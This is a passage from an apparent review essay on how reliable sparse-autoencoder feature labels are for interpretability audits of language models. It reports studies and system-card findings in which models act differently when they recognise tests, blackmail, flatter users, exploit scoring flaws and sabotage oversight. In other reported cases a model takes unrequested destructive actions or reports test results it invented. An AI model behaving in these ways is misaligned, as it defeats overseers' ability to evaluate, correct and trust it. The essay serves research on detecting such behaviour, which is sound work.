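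One label described a feature as responding to names such as "Bryson" and "Brianna". The label scored 0.77 on an older test, in which a language model uses the label to predict activations, but its purity was close to zero. The feature also responded to the word "is" in certain contexts and to some patterns in computer code. An auditor who trusted the older score would have had no reason to check whether the feature responded to anything besides names.

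Larger dictionaries were harder to label. When Puri and colleagues increased the number of features from about 16,000 to 65,000, average clarity fell from 0.57 to 0.46. They suggest that finer concepts are harder to describe precisely. Auditors who enlarge a dictionary to capture rare concepts may therefore find that the new features have the least reliable labels.

Measuring how often labels are wrong is hard without known correct labels. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) offer some indirect evidence in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained language models to describe a feature from its direction alone, using Neuronpedia's labels as the correct answers, and had another model judge how well the new descriptions matched those labels. A person then examined 100 descriptions that had scored zero.

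In 43.5% of these cases, the supposedly correct label was vague or wrong. One feature responded to phrases like "rather than" and "not", but its label was "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes". The trained model had correctly described the feature as marking contrasts. Another 18% involved features that activated on fewer than one token in 100,000, too rarely to characterise. The judge had made a mistake in 11%, and the remaining 27%, roughly, were ordinary errors by the trained model.

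The 43.5% covers only the cases Li and colleagues examined, in which two descriptions clashed. Bad labels should be much more common in those cases, so the figure is not an error rate for labels in general. The sample also leaves out features for which both descriptions were wrong in the same way, which is a serious gap if language models tend to mislabel unfamiliar concepts in similar ways.

### Three experts check a dictionary

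For DECODE, Kim and colleagues had people assess a whole dictionary of 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Three language models each wrote a label for every feature, and each label received three scores. Three interpretability researchers then worked separately in a visual tool that showed 20 activating passages per feature next to the labels and scores.

Each expert had about two hours, far too little time to read 16,384 features. The three experts assigned a final category by hand to 88, 85 and 106 features, and classifiers trained on their judgements sorted the rest. By this method, 45% to 51% of the features were well explained. Another 43% to 46% had no coherent pattern in their activating passages, and 5% to 9% had a pattern that the labels had missed, such as a shared word ending or topic. Fewer than 1% split a concept arbitrarily with another feature, a problem similar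 to feature absorption.

Kim and colleagues then compared the experts with a procedure that used only fixed thresholds, mostly on the label scores. The procedure identified 10% of the features with no coherent pattern and wrongly classified 58% of them as well explained, while the experts' sessions identified 67% to 87%. The procedure did better on well-explained features, recognising 84% of them against the experts' 55% to 75%, because the experts were stricter and sometimes rejected good labels. For a safety audit, the procedure's errors are worse, because they make features that nobody understands appear to be understood.

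The percentages for the whole dictionary are much less certain than the comparison suggests. The experts had read fewer than 1% of the features by hand, and classifiers sorted the rest poorly. The classifiers' macro-F1, which averages the F1 score over the five categories, was only 0.23 to 0.29, compared with 0.60 to 0.65 for the experts' own judgements. The experts found no coherent pattern in 18% to 24% of the features they read, while the classifiers produced a figure of 43% to 46%. The features the experts read were not a random sample, since the tool steered them towards typical cases and then ambiguous ones, but the true share could be well below the classifiers' figure.

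The reference answers also have limits. They covered 233 features, and one of the paper's authors settled each answer after reading a rationale by Claude Opus 4.8. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the answers reflect this author's interpretation of the categories. The results also come from one dictionary at one layer, and a different dictionary or layer might give quite different proportions.

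One expert's work suggests that labels can interfere with how people check them. The expert read the phrases the three labels shared before reading the passages. For one feature the shared phrase was "missing", so the expert looked for that idea, found few matches and rejected the labels. After looking more closely, the expert noticed paraphrases such as "citation omitted" and reversed the decision. The same thing happened with two other features.

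Kim and colleagues attribute these reversals to anchoring, in which early information influences later judgement too much. The other two experts read the passages first and didn't show the effect. The evidence is weak because it comes from one person and three features, and the reversals may have been correct. Labels can also help a reader who is stuck. Another expert, who couldn't find any pattern in one feature, took the phrase "careful examination of records" from the labels, checked it against the passages and rejected it.

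The recommendation to show auditors the passages before the labels still seems sensible, and it takes almost no effort to follow. It matters most for unfamiliar dangers. An auditor who has already read the label "server logs" will probably look for server logs in the passages and find them.

### Noise, or a pattern nobody recognised

A feature in which an expert finds no coherent pattern may be noise. A sparse autoencoder can use one feature for several unrelated things because this lowers its loss, and the model may contain nothing that corresponds to the combination. Kim and colleagues lean towards this explanation. They attribute these failures to the autoencoder's dictionary and recommend retraining it.

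But the expert may also have failed to recognise a real pattern. One expert nearly missed "citation omitted", even though that pattern has an ordinary English name. A feature like the one for reputation would look incoherent to anyone who saw only the passages that activate it, and Kim and colleagues accept that such features may deserve their own category. Twenty passages may also be too few, or too short, to reveal a pattern that depends on the wider context.

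Auditors who treat features with no apparent pattern as noise will probably ignore them. If 45% of the features in this dictionary have no apparent pattern, that is about 7,400 features. If 1% of those represent real concepts that nobody has recognised, a single layer would contain 74 such concepts, all in the group that an auditor is least likely to read.

Auditors can test whether a feature is noise before they have a name for it. They can strengthen the feature and see whether the model's output changes in a consistent way. Paulo and colleagues found that scores based on this sort of intervention distinguished a trained sparse autoencoder from a randomly initialised one. Auditors can also train another dictionary and check whether the feature reappears, although its absence would prove little, since real concepts can drop out between training runs. One of the experts in the DECODE study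 wanted to type in new text and see whether the feature activated, which is perhaps the most natural test. A feature that passes these tests deserves more work even if nobody can describe it yet.

However, the number of apparently incoherent features isn't an upper limit on the number of unrecognised concepts. The experts may have labelled some of these concepts with the nearest familiar word and considered the features well explained.

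### Do models have concepts that people have no word for?

If a concept has no word, better examples and more careful scoring may still not produce a good short label. Researchers disagree about how common such concepts are, and the evidence is indirect.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that people and machines differ even on concepts they seem to share. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network that tracked sentiment fairly well on a standard collection of text, which they called the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a new name such as "sentiment_M", with M for machine, because the familiar word makes it easier to assume that the unit works like human sentiment in every case. Auditors could easily do the same. The label "deception_M" would remind them that the feature may not activate on everything that people would call a lie.

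Hewitt and colleagues also propose teaching the model new words. They add a word to its vocabulary and train the list of numbers that represents it until prompts containing the word produce the desired behaviour. The model's existing weights stay unchanged. They made words for the length and diversity of responses, and another for the model's own concept of a good response. Such a word lets people refer to a machine concept and experiment with it before they can define it.

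A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), gives a small example of how a model may use language differently from people. The researchers trained a new word to make Google's Gemma 3 4B answer in a single sentence. When they asked the model for synonyms of the word, one of its answers was "lack". They call this a machine-only synonym, a word that has the relevant effect on the model but that people find unintuitive.

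This could be a problem for automated labelling, since a language model might choose a label that other language models interpret correctly but people do not. Scoring would not detect the mismatch, because the scorer is also a language model. But this was an informal experiment with one word, so it does not show how often such mismatches occur. Someone also has to choose which behaviour to train the word on, so the method is better for studying a strange concept than for finding one.

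The AlphaZero chess concepts mentioned earlier are firmer evidence. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, taught them to the grandmasters through example positions, which suggests that an auditor might learn to recognise a feature without being able to name it. But the researchers had looked for teachable concepts, so their success doesn't indicate how many concepts people couldn't learn.

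The main counterargument is that capable models converge. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that vision and language models increasingly agree on which items are similar as the models grow, and suggest that they are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence between models, and even with the human brain, "already overwhelming", though it finds no consensus on what they are converging to. If people are approaching the same model of reality, most machine concepts should eventually have human counterparts.

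Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen once machines outperform people. On their view, it may have narrowed only while models were catching up. They add that models still react to changes in their input that seem meaningless to people.

Researchers also disagree about how much convergence the measurements show. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues for a more limited version of the hypothesis. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), it found that larger models can get higher similarity scores for purely statistical reasons. After a correction for this, models still agreed increasingly about each item's nearest neighbours, but the trend towards agreement about overall structure largely disappeared. For example, two models might both place "violin" next to "cello" without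 agreeing about how far either is from "tax law". More recently, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can remove the overall trend, so whether overall structure converges remains an open question.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that, in language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the similarity between models was concentrated in the layers that process the input and did not extend to the computation that turns it into a decision. Models with random weights were even more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 against 0.612 on a common measure of similarity, so part of the agreement comes from shared architecture. If this is right, models may be less alike in how they decide what to do than in how they represent what they read. This matters for audits because a plan to mislead an overseer would presumably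 be part of how a model decides what to do.

Even strong convergence would allow exceptions, because these measures average over many items. If 99% of the features in a dictionary of 16,384 had clear human counterparts, about 164 would not. Agreement between models also doesn't show that they agree with people, since two models could share a concept that has no human word.

Convergence would help automated labelling if it meant that the labelling model had the same concepts as the model under study. Li and colleagues' results suggest that similarity matters. Their trained version of Llama 3.1 8B scored an average of 76 out of 100 when describing the original model's features, compared with 74 for the much larger Llama 3.1 70B and 70 for Qwen3 8B. Some of the gap may come from the difficulty of translating activations between models, so the lower scores don't prove that the other models lacked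 the concepts.

A model, or a close relative of it, is an attractive choice for labelling the model's own features, but this is risky in an audit because the model under suspicion would be helping to describe the evidence. Kim and colleagues cite experiments in which language models coordinated to write deceptive labels. Li and colleagues recommend checking a model's descriptions of itself against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

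## Features that were misread and later reinterpreted

An auditor can miss a danger by misreading a feature, so that its label describes the wrong pattern, or by labelling it accurately but not realising how it affects the model's behaviour. Researchers have published several cases in which somebody later revised the accepted view of a feature, or found that a feature with a dull name did something important. As far as anyone knows, none of these cases led to a failed audit, so the question for each is what an auditor who stopped at the obvious reading would have missed.

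### A neuron with three meanings

The earliest of these cases concerns BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neurons, which are single entries in an activation, rather than the features of a sparse autoencoder. They ran 164,246 sentences from the question site Quora through the model and read the ones that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer. These sentences asked what songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears meant. The neuron seemed to detect song titles, or perhaps questions phrased in that way.

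In the same model, the sentences with the strongest activations had different things in common when the text changed. In Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and reported an event, such as an air battle in 1940 or talks about a new football stadium. In novels, they described somebody taking an object out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

To find out whether neuron 221 was unusual, Bolukbasi and colleagues picked 25 neurons and 33 directions in the activations at random. Two people read each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it contained the strongest examples or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of strongest examples for neurons, compared with 14% of the random selections. But across four collections of text, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns. Readers also found patterns in 82% of the sets for random directions, so a readable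 pattern was no evidence that the model used that direction for anything.

This happens partly because each collection of sentences occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, and nearby sentences within a region tend to be about similar things. The ten sentences furthest along any direction therefore often lie close together and share a topic, whatever the direction represents. Annotators also vary in how readily they see patterns. One found patterns in 56% of the directions they read, while another found an average of 1.6 patterns per direction.

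Some directions did have a stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. In any one collection of text, 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs showed such a trend. In all four collections, 1.9% of pairs did, which is far more than chance would produce but a small fraction of the share found in any one collection.

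The neuron was misread, and testing it on new text revealed the error but didn't lead to a better interpretation. An auditor who had used only the Quora sentences would have labelled the neuron "song titles" and missed whatever it does on other text. The figures don't apply to dictionary features, since researchers turned to sparse autoencoders partly because single neurons respond to such mixtures. Dictionary features still have the same general problem, because their labels also come from a limited sample of text.

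### A base64 feature with no obvious rule

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) understood one feature roughly correctly but nearly missed the interesting part. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, they trained sparse autoencoders on a very small, one-layer language model. Their dictionary of 512 features had a single feature for base64, a way of writing any computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. In a dictionary of 4,096 features, three features covered the same strings. This looked like a fault, since one feature should have been enough.

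Two of the three features were fairly easy to explain. One responded mostly to letters in base64 strings and the other to digits. This distinction is useful to the model because the tokenizer combines two digits in a row into a single token, so a token made of digits is unlikely to come before another one. The third feature responded to some base64 strings and not others, with no obvious rule.

The puzzling feature responded particularly strongly to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces in a row. Following this clue, Bricken and colleagues decoded the strongest examples for all three features. Only the puzzling feature's examples contained stretches that decoded into ordinary text characters, which showed that the model was distinguishing encoded text from other encoded data.

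An automatic labeller would probably have called all three features "base64 strings", and that label would have scored well against random passages. It would have been incomplete rather than false, but it would not have shown that the model can tell an encoded message from an encoded image. An auditor who worried that a model might pass hidden messages in encoded form would want to know this.

Bricken and colleagues worked out what the feature meant after someone noticed one odd token and knew, or found out, what it stood for. This required no new text and no experiment on the model. They contrast the discovery with methods that look for things researchers already expect, and ask who would have known to look for this distinction. The dictionary had captured a concept nobody had anticipated, but the researchers recognised it partly by luck.

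### Features that are active all the time

A typical dictionary feature activates on very few tokens, but some, which researchers call dense features, activate on 10% to 50% of them. Dense features are hard to interpret from examples because almost any passage activates them.

One early view was that many dense features, which are active on a large share of text, were mistakes. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) examined the densest features in dictionaries for GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI model. A few had simple explanations, such as one that became more active later in a text. Others came in pairs pointing in nearly opposite directions, and the less active member of each pair always seemed uninterpretable. The paper conjectured that such pairs were "symptoms of optimization failure", with one feature cancelling out errors in the other.

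Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, then found a way to train most dense features out of a dictionary. Their usual sparsity penalty counts how many features are active on each token, so one feature active on 40% of tokens adds the same penalty as forty features active on 1% each. They added a term that grows with the square of the frequency. This term is proportional to 0.4² = 0.16 for the single feature and 40 × 0.01² = 0.004 for the forty, so training now strongly discourages the dense one. Most dense features disappeared, with a small loss of accuracy. Labels also tended to score better when the average gave more weight to more frequently active features.

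In *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, Smith and colleagues were unsure whether the new penalty was an improvement. Dense features might represent something meaningful that nobody had managed to interpret, and the penalty might only split each one into several equally obscure features. A reader who commented on the note similarly objected that interpretability scores could improve while the dictionary moved further from the features the model actually has.

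Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) provided better evidence with an intervention in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They took a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, set the part of the activations covered by its dense features to zero, and trained a new dictionary on what was left. If dense features came from the training procedure, they should have appeared again, but almost none did. When the researchers instead removed the part covered by an equal number of ordinary features, dense features appeared as before. The opposite pairs also make sense, because a feature's strength can't go below zero, so a dictionary needs two features to represent a quantity that can vary in both directions.

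Sun and colleagues later found functions for some of the dense features. Some track how far the current token is from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text. In one late layer, a fifth of the dense features raise or lower the chance that the next word begins with a particular letter. Others affect the uncertainty of the model's next-word predictions, which become more or less spread out when these features are removed.

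The strangest group of features seems to track the current topic of a text. In one text, a feature in the middle of the model was active on facts about a casino, and its opposite was active on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two features were active on healthcare and a press conference, respectively. When Sun and colleagues strengthened one feature in such a pair, the model's continuation tended to move towards the topic that feature had been active on in that text.

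Sun and colleagues then asked a language model to judge which feature a continuation matched. For the pairs that responded best to this treatment, the judge was undecided in only 2% to 5% of cases when it had examples from the same text, compared with 53% to 80% when the examples came from other texts. If these features work as markers for the current topic, no fixed label could describe them by subject. They don't claim to have proved this, since the features might instead represent a general property that is hard to put into words.

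The view that dense features are artefacts was therefore too broad, though it may be partly right. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of them, mostly in one small model, and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of ordinary features. None of the features they identified is dangerous, but an auditor who had filtered out dense features as noise would have discarded some of the model's information about its own uncertainty and about what it was currently discussing. A bad disposition that affected most of what a model writes might well be active on a large share of tokens too, and a penalty on frequent features would then make it harder to find.

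### "Fake or suspicious content"

The remaining cases matter more for safety, and their labels were mostly accurate. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes the company's pre-release audit of the model. Investigators compared an early version of the model with the final one, looking for features that had become more active on scenarios designed to tempt it into misconduct. On one set of scenarios, the feature whose activity increased most was labelled "fake or suspicious content". Other features that rose sharply on these tests responded to fiction, machine-generated text, and writing about AI safety.

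At face value, these labels describe the test material. The scenarios were fictional and a machine had written many of them, so an auditor could have accepted every label without investigating further. The lists of top features also included word fragments, colons in structured data and JavaScript code, which made the interesting entries easier to overlook. People had rewritten the automatic labels for all four features of interest, so the originals were presumably even less helpful.

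But the investigators had also noticed that, over the course of training, the model increasingly remarked in its answers that it seemed to be in a test. This led them to suspect that the features were part of how the model recognised an artificial situation, and that this recognition might affect its behaviour even when the model didn't mention it.

To check, they suppressed 14 directions in the activations, including the four features, one at a time on 100 scenarios. Without intervention, the model had said it was being tested in more than 80% of the scenarios and had never taken the harmful action. Suppressing any of the 14 made such remarks less frequent, and suppressing some of them also led to harmful actions in up to 8% or 9% of the scenarios. Ten random features, suppressed with the same strength, had a smaller effect on the remarks and produced no harmful actions.

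The result has limits. In a set of scenarios about financial crime, the model took no harmful actions, whatever the investigators suppressed. Even in the worst case on the original set, it misbehaved slightly less often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which did so about 11% of the time. Anthropic also couldn't rule out that some of the directions combined recognition of a test with good behaviour, so suppressing them might have removed both. Without any intervention, the features predicted only a small part of the variation in the model's behaviour.

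"Fake or suspicious content" was a fair description of what activated the feature, not a misreading, but it gave no hint of what the feature did. An auditor who searched the labels for "evaluation" or "deception" would not have found it. Missing it would arguably have been worse than missing one bad behaviour, because the model's good behaviour in tests depended partly on detecting that they were tests, which was a reason to distrust the rest of the audit. The investigators found no sign that the model was trying to fool them, but they note that their experiments couldn't exclude it.

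When Anthropic repeated the analysis on Claude Opus 4.5, the effect on behaviour was weaker. This time, random features had similar but smaller effects in some of the tests, so disturbing the model in any way probably caused part of the change. Anthropic has since reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use, though with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

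The audit of Claude Opus 4.5 also found a label that might mislead in the opposite direction. A "fraud/deception" feature often activated when a user asked the model to play a human character, even in a harmless training exercise for call-centre staff. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the model was checking if the request was deceptive or treating the role-play itself as deception. An auditor who took the label literally could have reported fraud there.

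### Sarcasm, understatement and a toxic character

If developers train GPT-4o to give bad car maintenance advice, it may later suggest robbing a bank to a user who needs money quickly. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the features responsible. They reasoned that people's descriptions of the training, such as "bad car advice", might not match what had changed inside the model.

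They used a dictionary of 2.1 million features to compare how GPT-4o processed 44 prompts before and after this kind of training. They took the 1,000 features that had increased most, strengthened each one in the original model, and kept the ten that most effectively produced misaligned answers. Weakening these features in the misaligned models improved their answers.

The most powerful of the ten features responds to speech by morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues named it "toxic persona". It also activates on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards, especially those that tell the model to adopt a character. Most of the other nine have unremarkable names, such as "sarcasm/satire", "understatement", "scathing review" and "first person narrative". "First person narrative" was only 573rd on the list of features that had increased.

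Wang and colleagues labelled these features after discovering what they did, so nobody misread them. But auditors usually start from a feature's label and then judge whether the feature is dangerous, and an auditor working in that order would be likely to misread them. The label "understatement" accurately describes a feature that activates on stories in which someone plays down something serious. The same feature also becomes more active in models that have learned to give subtly wrong advice. An auditor who read the label would think of fiction and probably never discover the link to wrong advice.

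An audit that ignored these features could have missed an early warning. The toxic persona feature was already more active when 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored 0% on the test for misaligned answers. Misaligned answers appeared in that test only when bad examples made up 25% of the health advice data or 75% of the code data. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model also scored 0% on the test, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

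Wang and colleagues point out that their task was easier than most audits. They already knew about the misbehaviour, could produce it reliably, and were comparing models separated by a short period of training. They also ranked the features using only the training data, without the test prompts, and the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. But they didn't find out whether anyone could pick those four from the hundred without a known misbehaviour to test them against.

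Later work suggests that auditors could have inspected the features all along. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four openly available models. Strengthening single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports extracting the relevant part of the activations before anyone had trained a misaligned version of the model. An auditor could therefore have examined it in advance, but would have needed to suspect a link between fictional villains and bad car advice.

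### Emotions that influence misconduct

The emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are the clearest example of an unexpected finding that nobody had misread. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues started with a list of 171 words for emotions and had the model write stories about characters who felt each one. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. This gave them a direction for "desperate", another for "calm", and so on.

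These emotion directions respond to meaning, not only to emotional words. When a user mentions taking a painkiller, for instance, their activation changes as the dose goes from safe to dangerous. The directions also affect the model's behaviour. Strengthening "blissful" while the model evaluated an activity raised the activity's rating by 212 points on a scale like the one used in chess, and strengthening "hostile" lowered it by 303. Most importantly for an audit, Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion directions influence how often the model blackmails people, flatters users, or exploits flaws in how a task is scored.

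An auditor working from a list of concepts such as deception and sabotage would have had little reason to examine "desperate". The concept has an ordinary name, so the auditor would have missed it only because nobody had listed it. Auditors also can't use a direction for a named concept, or any other probe, to find a state that nobody has thought to name.

Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion directions such as "desperate" track whichever emotion is relevant at the current token, which may belong to the user or to a character in a story. The directions are not, by themselves, a lasting record of how anyone feels. An auditor could therefore misread strong activity along "desperate" as a sign that the model's assistant character is desperate. For example, an alarm based on that direction might go off because a user had received an eviction notice.

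### What exposed the errors

Testing an interpretation on new text takes the least effort of these checks and requires no theory about what might be wrong. Bolukbasi and colleagues only had to run the same model on different sentences. But this check can show that an interpretation is wrong without showing what the right one is, and neuron 221 still has no agreed meaning. It would also have done little to correct the label "fake or suspicious content", since more examples of fakery would only have confirmed it.

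Interventions can reveal what a feature's label leaves out because they test what the feature does. Sun and colleagues removed part of the activations and retrained, and so showed that dense features were real before they could say what most of them meant. In the other cases, however, the investigators needed a behaviour to measure. They could connect "understatement" with misaligned answers only because they had a test for misaligned answers. Interventions also disturb the model, so the comparison with random features is especially important in the experiments on test recognition.

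Comparing two models cut 2.1 million features to a list that people could work through, but it didn't identify which of those were important. Chance played some part in most of the cases, and in the base64 case the decisive clue came by chance.

In both model comparisons, visible behaviour helped point to the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was saying that it was in a test, and GPT-4o was recommending crimes. It is much less clear that anyone would have investigated features labelled "fake or suspicious content" or "scathing review" in a model that showed no outward sign of a problem, which is when an interpretability audit would be most valuable.

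### Why the known cases give no error rate

Published reinterpretations do not show whether misreadings are rare or common, because an error becomes known only after somebody has corrected it. Suppose that researchers have labelled 10,000 features and later corrected five of the labels. Those five corrections could mean that only five labels were wrong (0.05%), if researchers catch every error, or that 1,000 were wrong (10%), if they catch one error in 200.

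Corrected errors probably also differ from those that remain. Researchers are more likely to return to a feature when the model is visibly misbehaving, and more likely to publish a new reading if they can explain it. The base64 feature turned out to follow a rule that any programmer would understand. If no one had been able to state the rule, the feature would probably still look like a fault in the dictionary. Known corrections are therefore least informative about concepts that people have no word for.

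The corrected readings may also need correcting, since reinterpreting a feature only means that someone has examined it more carefully than usual. Sun and colleagues leave open what their topic markers represent, and Anthropic has more than one explanation for its results on test recognition.

Bolukbasi and colleagues chose their neurons at random, so their average of 2.5 patterns is a fair, if rough, estimate for BERT neurons on those four collections of text. A similar estimate for dictionary features would require a random sample of labelled features, rather than a collection of famous mistakes, with each feature checked on unfamiliar text and by intervention. Even then, the estimate would leave out any errors that those checks can't detect.

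## Choosing where to look: searching with and without a list of dangers

Auditors can interpret only the features they choose to read, and they will never read most of them. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) report in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of informal research notes from Anthropic, that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations. They call many of the features "boring" because they concern syntax or word choice. Auditors need some rule for deciding which features to read, and that rule affects which unfamiliar dangers they could find.

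### Labels, suspicious text and random samples

The quickest rule is to search the labels for words like "deception" and "sabotage", which takes seconds even in a dictionary with millions of features. It works well if the danger is on the list and its feature is labelled accurately. But a search for "deception" would have missed "secrecy in interactions", the feature that did respond in the party game. Searching by meaning instead of exact words would probably find it, since secrecy is close to deception, but would be less likely to find "understatement", the feature linked to subtly wrong advice. A concept that has no word can't be on the list, so the auditor would find its feature only if the label happened to contain a listed word.

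Auditors can also rank features by how active they are on suspicious text. Der and colleagues say their team typically finds transcripts in which a model behaves worryingly, then looks for important features that are active in them. A feature with a dull label can get onto the shortlist this way. But strong activity alone is a poor guide, because a feature can be just as active on honest text. Suppose that, on 100 deceptive transcripts, a feature for bulleted lists has an average strength of 8 and a feature for concealment has an average strength of 3. On 100 similar but honest transcripts, the averages are 8 and 0.5. Ranking the features by the difference between their two averages, instead of by strength on the deceptive transcripts, moves concealment from second place to first.

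Anthropic used contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant features in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, though Der and colleagues say that studying transcripts through their features is still unwieldy. The method also depends on someone finding or writing the suspicious text. If a model misbehaves only during long, unsupervised jobs, and all the suspicious transcripts are short chats, the relevant feature may never become active. The comparison will also miss a disposition that is equally active in the suspicious and the ordinary text.

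An open search, in which auditors read features at random, doesn't exclude any concept in advance, but it takes a lot of work. If 5 of the 16,384 features in a dictionary represent dangers, a random sample of 500 has only a 14% chance of including any of them. Auditors would have to read about 6,000 features to raise that chance to 90%. The experts in the DECODE study each sorted about 90 features in two hours, and at that pace 6,000 would take one person about 130 hours. That is for one small dictionary at one layer, and the reader would still have to recognise the danger on seeing it.

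A language model can review far more features than a person can, but someone has to specify what it should report. If the instruction is to report anything concerning, the search still relies on an implicit list, which is whatever the model would flag as concerning. This list is hard to check for gaps because nobody has written it down.

Der and colleagues reduce the amount of reading under any of these rules by averaging a model's activations over a whole turn of a conversation and training a sparse autoencoder on the averages. If a turn has 500 tokens and 100 features are active on each, an ordinary dictionary gives the auditor 50,000 activations to interpret, while a turn-averaged dictionary with the same number of active features gives 100.

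In one example, a model wrongly answered that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it is 95. The strongest ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles, which is much closer to what an auditor would want to know. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the turn-averaged set as the more complete description of a turn 77% of the time. The averaged features were worse at identifying a particular turn among ten, scoring 74% against 95% for the ordinary features.

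Averaging should also make brief signals harder to see. A pattern with strength 10 on a single token adds only 0.02 to the average over 500 tokens. If a model represents a dangerous intention only briefly, a turn-averaged dictionary might not capture it.

### How Anthropic chose features for recent models

Anthropic has searched both with and without a list of dangers in its recent audits. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, describes monitoring that began with a list of concepts, including reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), unsafe behaviour, deception, awareness of being tested, and distress. An automated process built pairs of contrasting texts and used them to find features for each concept. The investigators then added notable features they had come across while studying individual transcripts.

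The investigators used these features to monitor samples of the model's training transcripts. The system flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and the investigators discarded groups in which the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about the concept or writing fiction. People then read the most concerning groups.

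This process found cases that would have been easy to overlook. In one training task, the model needed to delete some files, but a bug had left it without the deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. That was a valid solution, and the transcript might have looked harmless to someone skimming it. But a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model considered the idea. Anthropic worried that rewarding this episode could teach the model to ignore restrictions it internally represented as moral.

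The process could still miss an unfamiliar concept. Investigators could add a concept to the original list only if they noticed its feature in a transcript they were already investigating. Because the system used the highest activation, it might not flag a feature that was weakly active throughout a transcript. If a bad state was also common in the reference set, only its strongest instances would have crossed the threshold.

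In a separate investigation of the same model, Anthropic started from the known problem that an earlier version sometimes took destructive actions, such as deleting files without being asked. The investigators strengthened each of a wide range of candidates, including directions for emotions and personality traits, and measured how often the model took a destructive action. Strengthening "peaceful" and "relaxed" made such actions more common, apparently because the model deliberated less before acting. Strengthening a feature for "unsafe and risky code" strongly suppressed one model's search for credentials it shouldn't have had. An auditor who tested only features with alarming labels would have missed that strengthening calm ones could increase destructive actions.

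By September, Anthropic was using a more open search. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an investigator agent with a tool that translates activations into prose, the same kind of tool that helped explain the unexpected Russian replies. The agent looked for places where the model's internal activity differed from what it wrote, or went beyond what its behaviour showed. Claude grouped the findings into patterns, and people reviewed them.

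In one pattern, the model took a consequential action nobody had asked for while internally representing the user as having approved it. Few auditors would probably have put imagined permission on a list of dangers. In another case, the model rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game and reported test results, although it had no way to run code. The translations of its activations described the model as inventing the experiment. Anthropic concluded that these patterns were consistent with earlier models and did not indicate significant misalignment.

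The investigator could report any concept it found, but it read transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning. This made it less likely to encounter a danger with no visible symptom. At least one transcript came from Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, which uses about 2,100 scenarios, most of them written by hand. Anthropic says that this audit gives too little weight to languages other than English, has limited coverage of very long sessions, and has trouble reproducing situations in which several models work together. A feature active only in those situations would rarely appear in the audit's transcripts, so the investigator would rarely have a chance to report it.

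A later audit combined open reading with fixed categories. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 describes an investigator that reviews each transcript with interpretability tools and a judge that then scores it from 1 to 10 on named dimensions. A score of 6 or more means that an internal state is connected to a concrete choice the model made. For awareness of being tested, 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 35% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Fixed dimensions make such comparisons possible, but a strange state that fits none of them has no score of its own, so it could be missing from the statistics even if the investigator noticed it.

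### Ten kinds of manipulation

These audits don't show how much a list helps, because nobody knows what the audits missed. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested this in *Unknown Unknowns*, using a problem with known answers. They asked language models to judge whether replies from other models were manipulative, and varied how much information the judges had about what to look for.

The test covered ten kinds of manipulation:

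- strategic vagueness
- false claims of authority
- excessive caution that blocks legitimate questions
- invented consensus
- unsafe coding advice
- covert advertising
- political manipulation
- telling users what they already believe
- emotional manipulation
- disinformation and bias

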